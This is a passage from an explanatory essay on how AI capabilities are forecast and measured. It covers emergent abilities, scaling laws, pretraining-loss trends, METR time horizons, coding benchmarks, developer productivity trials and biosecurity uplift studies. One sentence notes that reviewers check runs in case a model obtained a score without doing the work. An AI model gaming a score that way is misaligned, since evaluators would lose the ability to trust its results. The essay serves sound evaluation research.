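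Loss can also hide an ability because it is averaged over every token in the test text, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill. If one token in 10,000 depends on multiplication, and a model goes from predicting those tokens very badly to predicting them perfectly, its average loss might fall by 0.0003. That drop would be too small to notice on a scaling curve, but the new ability would matter a great deal to a user who needed the model to multiply.

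### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not predict it. The paper collects dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, no model did better than guessing until one was trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

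Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. They gave models of the GPT-3 family problems such as multiplying two two-digit numbers. Under exact scoring, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they instead counted how many digits needed correcting, the same answers improved gradually with model size. With many more test questions, even the small models scored measurably above chance under exact scoring. More than 92 per cent of the abilities that others had called emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a sufficiently strict scoring rule.

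The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on some of their tasks improved in models that still scored at chance, and warned that exact scoring could hide gradual progress. Schaeffer and colleagues did not show that exact scores rise gradually. A program with one wrong character may not run, so for its user the sudden improvement is real. Their result is most useful for forecasting, because a tester who finds the right gradual measure can sometimes predict the improvement.

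However, a gradual measure does not always help. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tracked the scores of models of several sizes as they trained on the same data. On some tasks, including school mathematics and a broad test of academic knowledge, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the multiple-choice tests, the threshold remained even with scores that give partial credit. "Mirage" is therefore too strong as a general verdict. Scoring explains many of the published jumps, but some abilities do seem to start at a threshold, much as the drag on a cylinder changes when the flow around it turns turbulent.

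### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

Developers often predict a task score in two stages. They first use small models to forecast the probability that a large one will give to the correct answers, then use a curve, usually S-shaped, to convert that probability into a score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey et al., 2024) describes how Meta did this for its largest Llama 3 model. Training each small model took at most 10²² operations, while training the large one took 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly 4,000 times as many. The forecast was only slightly too low on a set of school science questions.

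One successful forecast does not show how often the method works. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts for two models on eight multiple-choice tests, made from small models that together took about 1 per cent of the two target models' compute. The forecasts for both models were within two percentage points on four tests, but the average error on the other four was about seven points. An error of that size might not matter to a company choosing training data, but it could easily put the forecast on the wrong side of a safety threshold.

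The most discouraging evidence comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which reanalysed another group's results on 46 downstream tasks, meaning tasks that people want a model to do after training. Performance improved predictably as loss fell on 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores got worse, jumped suddenly, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. Apparently harmless choices, such as which text to use for measuring loss, could also change the trend completely.

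The same results had supported a more optimistic conclusion in the original analysis, which averaged many tasks together. Tasks that improve faster than expected can then offset those that improve more slowly. Both conclusions can be right, but a developer worried about one dangerous skill needs a forecast for that skill. The 39 per cent figure may be too pessimistic for frontier models, since the reanalysed models were small and many could barely do the harder tasks, but developers also have to make their forecasts from small models.

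### When the recipe changes

A scaling law describes models trained by one recipe, with the same kind of network, data and training method at every size. Language models trained this way can show something close to the similarity that engineers look for in physical models. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) compares how loss falls during training in models of different sizes. After a simple rescaling, the curves lie on top of one another if the developer adjusts the training settings for each size in a particular way. The curves track loss during training, so their match doesn't show what the finished models can do.

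If small models are trained in an unsuitable way, their results can fit a smooth curve but give poor advice about large models. In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that size and text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. They traced part of the disagreement to a training setting that the earlier team had not adjusted to the length of each run. To test their own advice, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, but Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on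 a test of academic knowledge, compared with Gopher's 60 per cent.

Some improvements are also hard to detect in small models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a network design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer that tried this design only at the smaller scale might reject it. If the developer adopted it, a forecast that assumed a 10 per cent efficiency gain at every scale would underestimate the large model's performance.

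The largest recent change of recipe came after pretraining. Since 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, a second stage in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Anthropic has compared the loss of several models with their scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

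| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3's capability score was 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had about the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss was a better guide to capability when the training recipe stayed similar. OpenAI did not use large-scale reinforcement learning for either GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored ten points higher.

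### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI published its loss figures on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Because the difference in loss compounds with each token, the newer model would, on average, give a 100-token passage a probability more than three million times higher than GPT-4 would.

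*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the research organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models to measure how abruptly the trend changed. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and METR's range is about four to ten, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

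A forecaster who extended the first line in February would have expected loss to fall by less than 0.02 by November. On the second line, it fell by nearly 0.12 in those nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one.

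The break does not refute scaling laws, because the lines relate loss to the date and a scaling law relates it to compute. Raschka asked for the same graph with compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs. A rough calculation suggests that larger runs cannot explain most of the fall. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the increase in pretraining compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 at a factor of ten. Loss fell by only about 0.034 between the two models. If every further tenfold increase had the same effect, reaching a loss of 0.76 would take over 2,000 times as much compute as GPT-4.5, or more if returns diminished, as scaling laws predict. OpenAI could not have added that much in under two years. Either its methods and data improved greatly, or GPT-4.5 had used its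 compute poorly.

One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues for a more ordinary one, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If so, the steep line partly reflects delayed progress that was missing from the flat one, and it should become less steep once OpenAI has caught up.

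Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. If AI assistance had caused the whole acceleration, both curves should show a similar break, unless OpenAI had benefited much more from it. Two curves are too few to settle the matter. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) also points out that only the shapes of the curves can be compared, since each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

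The measurements are open to some doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, and notes that the company used only a small amount of test data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. The test data are OpenAI's own code, so adding more code to the training text could lower the loss without improving the model as much at other tasks.

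The models' capabilities and their loss improved at different times. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. When loss fell steeply in 2026, two broad capability indices showed no matching break in trend. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem. A model that reasons well at length can do better on benchmarks with little change in loss, and OpenAI's models have varied in how much of their progress came from lower loss and how much from better reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that received less review than its reports.

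Developers also cannot tell from loss which abilities will come next. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's forecast likewise gives a range of loss, 0.68 to 0.70, in which to expect something important, but does not specify what a developer should test for.

### Compute or a capability index

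Compute has a practical advantage over any test score because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. A government can therefore attach duties to large training runs before the models exist. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Compute is also harder to inflate than a benchmark score, which can rise if a model has memorised the answers. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's loss accurately from compute, using a fixed training recipe.

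The training recipe has changed over time. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to capability growth in recent years, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. For example, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. Individually, those models would fall below California's threshold.

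The threshold also becomes less meaningful as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 10²⁵ in two years. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the route to more advanced AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and recommended that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as the number. Compute can still help a government decide which developers to watch, but it is a poor estimate of what their models can do.

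A capability index includes progress from every source, because it starts from results. The version by the research group Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Its method treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*M* − *D*)))

where *M* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The method estimates all three from the scores of many models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If *s* is 0.2, a model five points more capable scores 73 per cent, and one five points less capable scores 27 per cent. An evaluator can therefore turn a forecast of the index into a forecast for a particular benchmark, as long as other models have already taken it.

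Epoch AI's scores for leading models allow a simple check of how well the index can be extrapolated. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 in November. A straight line through those two points predicts 156.0 for 5 March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6. The line predicted only a little more than half of the gain since November. Replacing Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.2 Pro, released three weeks later, raises the prediction to 157.9, an error of less than one point. The index was moderately predictable over a few months, but the forecast depended noticeably on which model supplied the second point.

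Longer forecasts can miss a change of trend. Epoch AI compared several kinds of curve by how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of its four measures of capability. Two straight lines fitted those three measures best, one for models trained to reason at length and another for the rest, and the line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) dates the change in the overall frontier to mid-to-late 2024 and estimates that the slope roughly doubled. Someone who extended the older line would have missed about half of the later progress. The index is still the better guide for short forecasts of general ability, because new scores would have revealed the error within months, whereas a forecaster who counted only pretraining compute could have gone on making it.

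The next forecast depends on why the trend changed. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 and thought that AI had probably caused much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have had the same one-time speed-up from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier. In that case, progress should continue along the new line, whereas the line may keep getting steeper if AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could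 help competitors.

Even with a correct forecast of the index, researchers could not predict how a model would score on some dangerous tasks. The formula converts general capability into a score only when the task's difficulty, *D*, is known, and researchers estimate *D* from models that have already attempted the task. They have no value of *D* for a dangerous task that no model has yet attempted or that nobody can safely set.

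## From benchmark tasks to real work

A developer that has correctly forecast a benchmark score still has to work out what the score means. Psychologists have long had this problem with tests for people, and they ask about two kinds of validity. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, and external validity is how well the result holds outside the test.

Suppose a company gives a model 100 faulty programs, checks each repair automatically, and calls the score "programming skill". If the model remembers the repaired programs from its training, the score measures memory, and the test lacks construct validity. Even if the score does measure skill at finding and fixing faults, the model may do badly on the company's own programs, which may be older and larger and come with vague customer complaints instead of clear descriptions. The test would then lack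 external validity. A test can also have external validity without construct validity. A test meant to measure reasoning might really measure familiarity with a popular software library, yet predict very well how a model will do at a company that uses that library.

General Atomic's 1959 flights had both problems as a test of stability, because they were too short and the company later designed a ship with different shock absorbers.

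### Measuring difficulty in human hours

A score of 70 per cent means little to anyone who has not seen the questions. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR proposed a more familiar unit, the time people need to complete a task. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people finish in 2 and 8 hours, the task counts as 4 hours long. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. METR then gives the model tools and runs it six times on each task. A program scores the results,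 and reviewers check suspicious runs in case the model got the score without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon (the task length at which *P* is 50 per cent), and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and *β* is 0.7, the model succeeds on about 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore about one hour.

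In March 2025, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the collection soon began to run short of tasks that were hard for better models. METR enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

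Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model solves nearly all the shorter tasks, its horizon depends on a few long ones, and people have often estimated how long those take instead of timing them.

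A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a model with a 12-hour horizon does not have even odds on every 12-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a particular task of that length would learn more from letting the model try it than from knowing the horizon.

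### Seven months or four

Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the enlarged collection, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. The table shows how a 16-hour horizon would grow over two years at different doubling times, counting 40 hours as a working week.

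| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11 times | 172 hours (about 4 weeks) |
| 4.4 months | 44 times | 702 hours (about 18 weeks) |
| 4 months | 64 times | 1,024 hours (about 26 weeks) |
| 3.6 months | 102 times | 1,625 hours (about 41 weeks) |

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This is good evidence that the trend does not depend on a few tasks with inaccurate human times, but a forecaster needs more precision. If the doubling time is four months, the time horizon grows 64-fold in two years. If it is 10 per cent longer or shorter, the growth is 44-fold or 102-fold.

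The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If two people finish a task in four hours and three others give up, METR records four hours, so the task looks shorter than it was for most of those who tried it. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. METR also notes that the people it pays are new to each project and probably take longer than a professional who knows the code, so horizons measured against such professionals would be shorter.

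Equal multiples of task length also do not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this may explain some of their earlier progress but not the rapid doubling of their time horizons since.

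### Code that passes and code that people accept

METR's tasks have clear criteria that a program can check. Most coding benchmarks work this way, and their scores are only as reliable as the checks. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best known, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and its solution counts if it passes the benchmark's tests.

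OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, for two reasons that Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the audited tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59 per cent of them, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark.

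Memorised problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, but there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel. If a test requires a function name that the problem description never mentions, a good programmer will probably choose another name and fail, while a model that has memorised the original solution will pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorisation rather than better programming.

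Code can pass a fair test and still be unacceptable, for example because it is hard to read or because it changes parts of the program that it should have left alone. In August 2025, METR reported an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source projects. About 38 per cent of its attempts passed the projects' tests, but none was ready for use without further work.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, tries to apply this stricter standard. It grades a change on whether the project's maintainer, who decides which contributions to accept, would merge it into the code. In Anthropic's comparison of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1 per cent. That figure and METR's zero come from different tasks, so the difference between them does not measure progress. But models can now meet a standard that Claude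 3.7 Sonnet never met in METR's experiment. The new benchmark probably has better construct validity as a test of professional programming, though its tasks still begin after someone has decided what to change, which is often the harder part of a programmer's job.

METR has also moved towards work that is harder to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports its latest tests, which added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are too few to measure a general weakness in judgement, but they show why a horizon based on checkable tasks should not be applied to a job such as choosing a research direction,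 where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

A benchmark usually tests a model working alone, but many people work with a model's help. METR studied this kind of work in a randomised trial, published in July 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

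The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The error in their estimates is at least as important as the slowdown, because companies often judge AI tools by asking staff how much time they save.

The slowdown is compatible with the rapid rise in time horizons. METR's benchmark tasks are suited to newcomers, because the instructions contain everything needed. The developers in the trial knew their projects far better than the model did, and much of what they knew was not written down. The trial also has limited external validity, because it covered only a few people, mature projects with high standards, and models that are now very old for the field.

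METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9 per cent. The true speed-up was probably larger, because 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and these may have been the tasks on which AI helped most. METR decided to change the design, because it gets harder to find people willing to work without AI for comparison as AI becomes more useful.

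### Tasks inside an AI company

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete, unaided, the tasks that the company's own researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. These tasks are real requests, so the results avoid much of the doubt about whether a benchmark resembles real work.

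The average combines very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when they monitored training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time when they wrote complex inference code, the software that runs a trained model for its users. If four-fifths of a team's tasks were of the first kind and one-fifth of the second, agents would complete 68 per cent of them. With the proportions reversed, they would complete 36 per cent. A company's success rate could therefore almost double or halve because its mix of tasks changed, even if the model stayed the same.

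Researchers also choose which tasks to give an agent. They presumably avoid tasks they expect it to fail, which makes the success rate higher than it would be for all research tasks. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, and the success rate then understates the improvement.

Whether a 46 per cent success rate is useful depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and a failed attempt leaves nothing worth keeping. If checking takes 20 minutes, the researcher needs on average 20 minutes plus 54 per cent of three hours, or just under two hours in total. If checking takes 100 minutes, the total is about 3 hours 17 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. The agent saves time on average only if checking takes less than about 83 minutes. That limit would be about 142 minutes with a success rate of 79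 per cent, and 45 minutes with 25 per cent. Checking time may also explain part of the slowdown in METR's trial, since experts with high standards need time to review and correct what a model writes.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam estimates that the leading models' 80 per cent horizon on METR's scale would have been 26.7 hours in September 2026. This is 133 times the horizon he derives for OpenAI's internal tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models on METR's tasks and the companies' internal tasks, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

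The direction of Naam's conclusion is convincing, but the ratios are not reliable measures of the gap. The benchmark side is extrapolated from a capability index, and 26.7 hours is well above the 16 hours at which METR's measurements become unreliable. The choice of an 80 per cent success rate also matters. If 15 per cent of real requests are impossible or too unclear for anyone to complete, an agent must succeed on 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall, so even a highly capable agent will have a very short horizon at that level. At 50 per cent the gap looks much smaller. OpenAI's agents succeeded nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours, while METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. That was an older model, however, and the gap may be wider for newer ones.

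### When benchmarks lag behind

Benchmarks can also make AI look less capable than it is. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest 50 per cent horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The old trend implied slightly less than 20. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. But the benchmark was close to its ceiling, so it could not show how large the improvement was. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 began at 5.3 hours, barely above the five hours estimated for the model before it.

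Testers may also give a model fewer resources than its best-equipped users do. METR reduces this problem by tuning its set-up on a small group of tasks before the main test and checking that the model had enough computing time. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies run their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public. That number is plainly a rough guess, but a company that can run thousands of attempts and recognise a correct answer could solve problems that its model would nearly always fail to solve in six runs.

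Benchmark scores are therefore likely to err in different directions for different kinds of work. Where a program can easily check the answer, as in much of mathematics and some programming, a company can run the model many times and discard the failures, so a single-run score may understate what the company can achieve. Where checking requires an expert who knows the project, each extra attempt gives that expert more work, and the score is more likely to overstate the model's usefulness.

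Outsiders face a further delay because companies use models they have not released. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could still believe that the pace of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump, while the acceleration was clear from Anthropic's internal models. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it examined Anthropic's data. However, METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to combine it.

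## Harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks

A company that doubts a programming benchmark can check it by giving the model some real programming work. Evaluators cannot check a test of weapon-making or network attack this way, because the real task is the harm they want to prevent. Instead, they test a safe activity that seems to require the same abilities, much as experimenters have used chemical explosives to reproduce the air blast of nuclear ones.

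Evaluators have to judge a substitute by how closely it resembles the dangerous task, because they have no theory comparable to the physics of air blast for determining how well a biology exam substitutes for laboratory work. The table lists the main substitutes, roughly from least to most realistic.

| Substitute | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Facts, and advice on experiments that have gone wrong | Anyone who has to ask the right question and act on the answer |
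| Planning exercises | A person with a model and several hours to write a plan | Materials, equipment, manual skill and any check that the plan works |
| Benign laboratory work | Real equipment and harmless organisms | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project |
| Simulated computer networks | A complete attack on working software | The people and programs that defend a real network |

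When people take part, evaluators usually measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses uplift as a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without. The ratio is easy to compare between studies but doesn't show the starting point. Going from 1 success in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 gives a ratio of 5, while going from 20 per cent to 40 per cent gives a ratio of 2. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that AI has made a new kind of attacker possible. In a small trial, however, everyone without AI may fail just by bad luck, since ten people who each have a 10 per cent chance of success will all fail about a third of the time.

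### Written questions and plans

Models do very well on written biology tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that the leading model answered 43.8 per cent of questions correctly on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems with laboratory experiments. Virologists working within their own specialties answered 22.1 per cent correctly. Neither the model nor the virologists had to carry out the experiments.

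A model's high score is useful to a novice only if the novice can get the same answers from the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most did one longer computing task each.

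Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. This is a large effect, an increase by a factor of about 3.4. The paper describes it as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, and the review repeats the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success with and without models, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

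On the virology test, novices with models scored 27.7 per cent, more than the experts' 22.2 per cent, but the models often did better without the novices. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 per cent alone, while novices using models scored 25.3 per cent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, novices with models scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. A model's own score can therefore overstate or understate what people can do with it.

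Models gave no advantage on one long virology task, in which novices scored 53.4 per cent with them and 58.2 per cent without. The researchers gave all participants a published paper that described the key method, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result less certain, but the explanation is plausible, since uplift depends on what people can find without AI.

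Planning exercises are more realistic because each participant has to produce a whole procedure, but the results vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues list earlier studies with ratios from 0.94, in a trial of 15 teams, to 2.5, in one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.1 in one Anthropic study and 1.5 in another that asked for the same kind of plan. A developer who compared a new model with only one of these figures could easily mistake a difference between studies for a difference between models.

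Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example, in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Graders checked these hypothetical plans for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. This design is suited to testing whether releasing Beam adds to a risk that Kimi K3 already creates. But Reflection concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift to novice threat actors", which a comparison between two models cannot show. Measuring how much either one helps would require a group without any model. The sample was also small, with one significant outlier, and Reflection says the study is not statistically significant.

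### 153 novices in a laboratory

The largest test of hands-on work is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked independently in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

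The participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring genetic material. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group produced them.

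Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of the three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus) as its main outcome, and only nine people completed all three.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | *P* = 0.059 |
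| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | *P* = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

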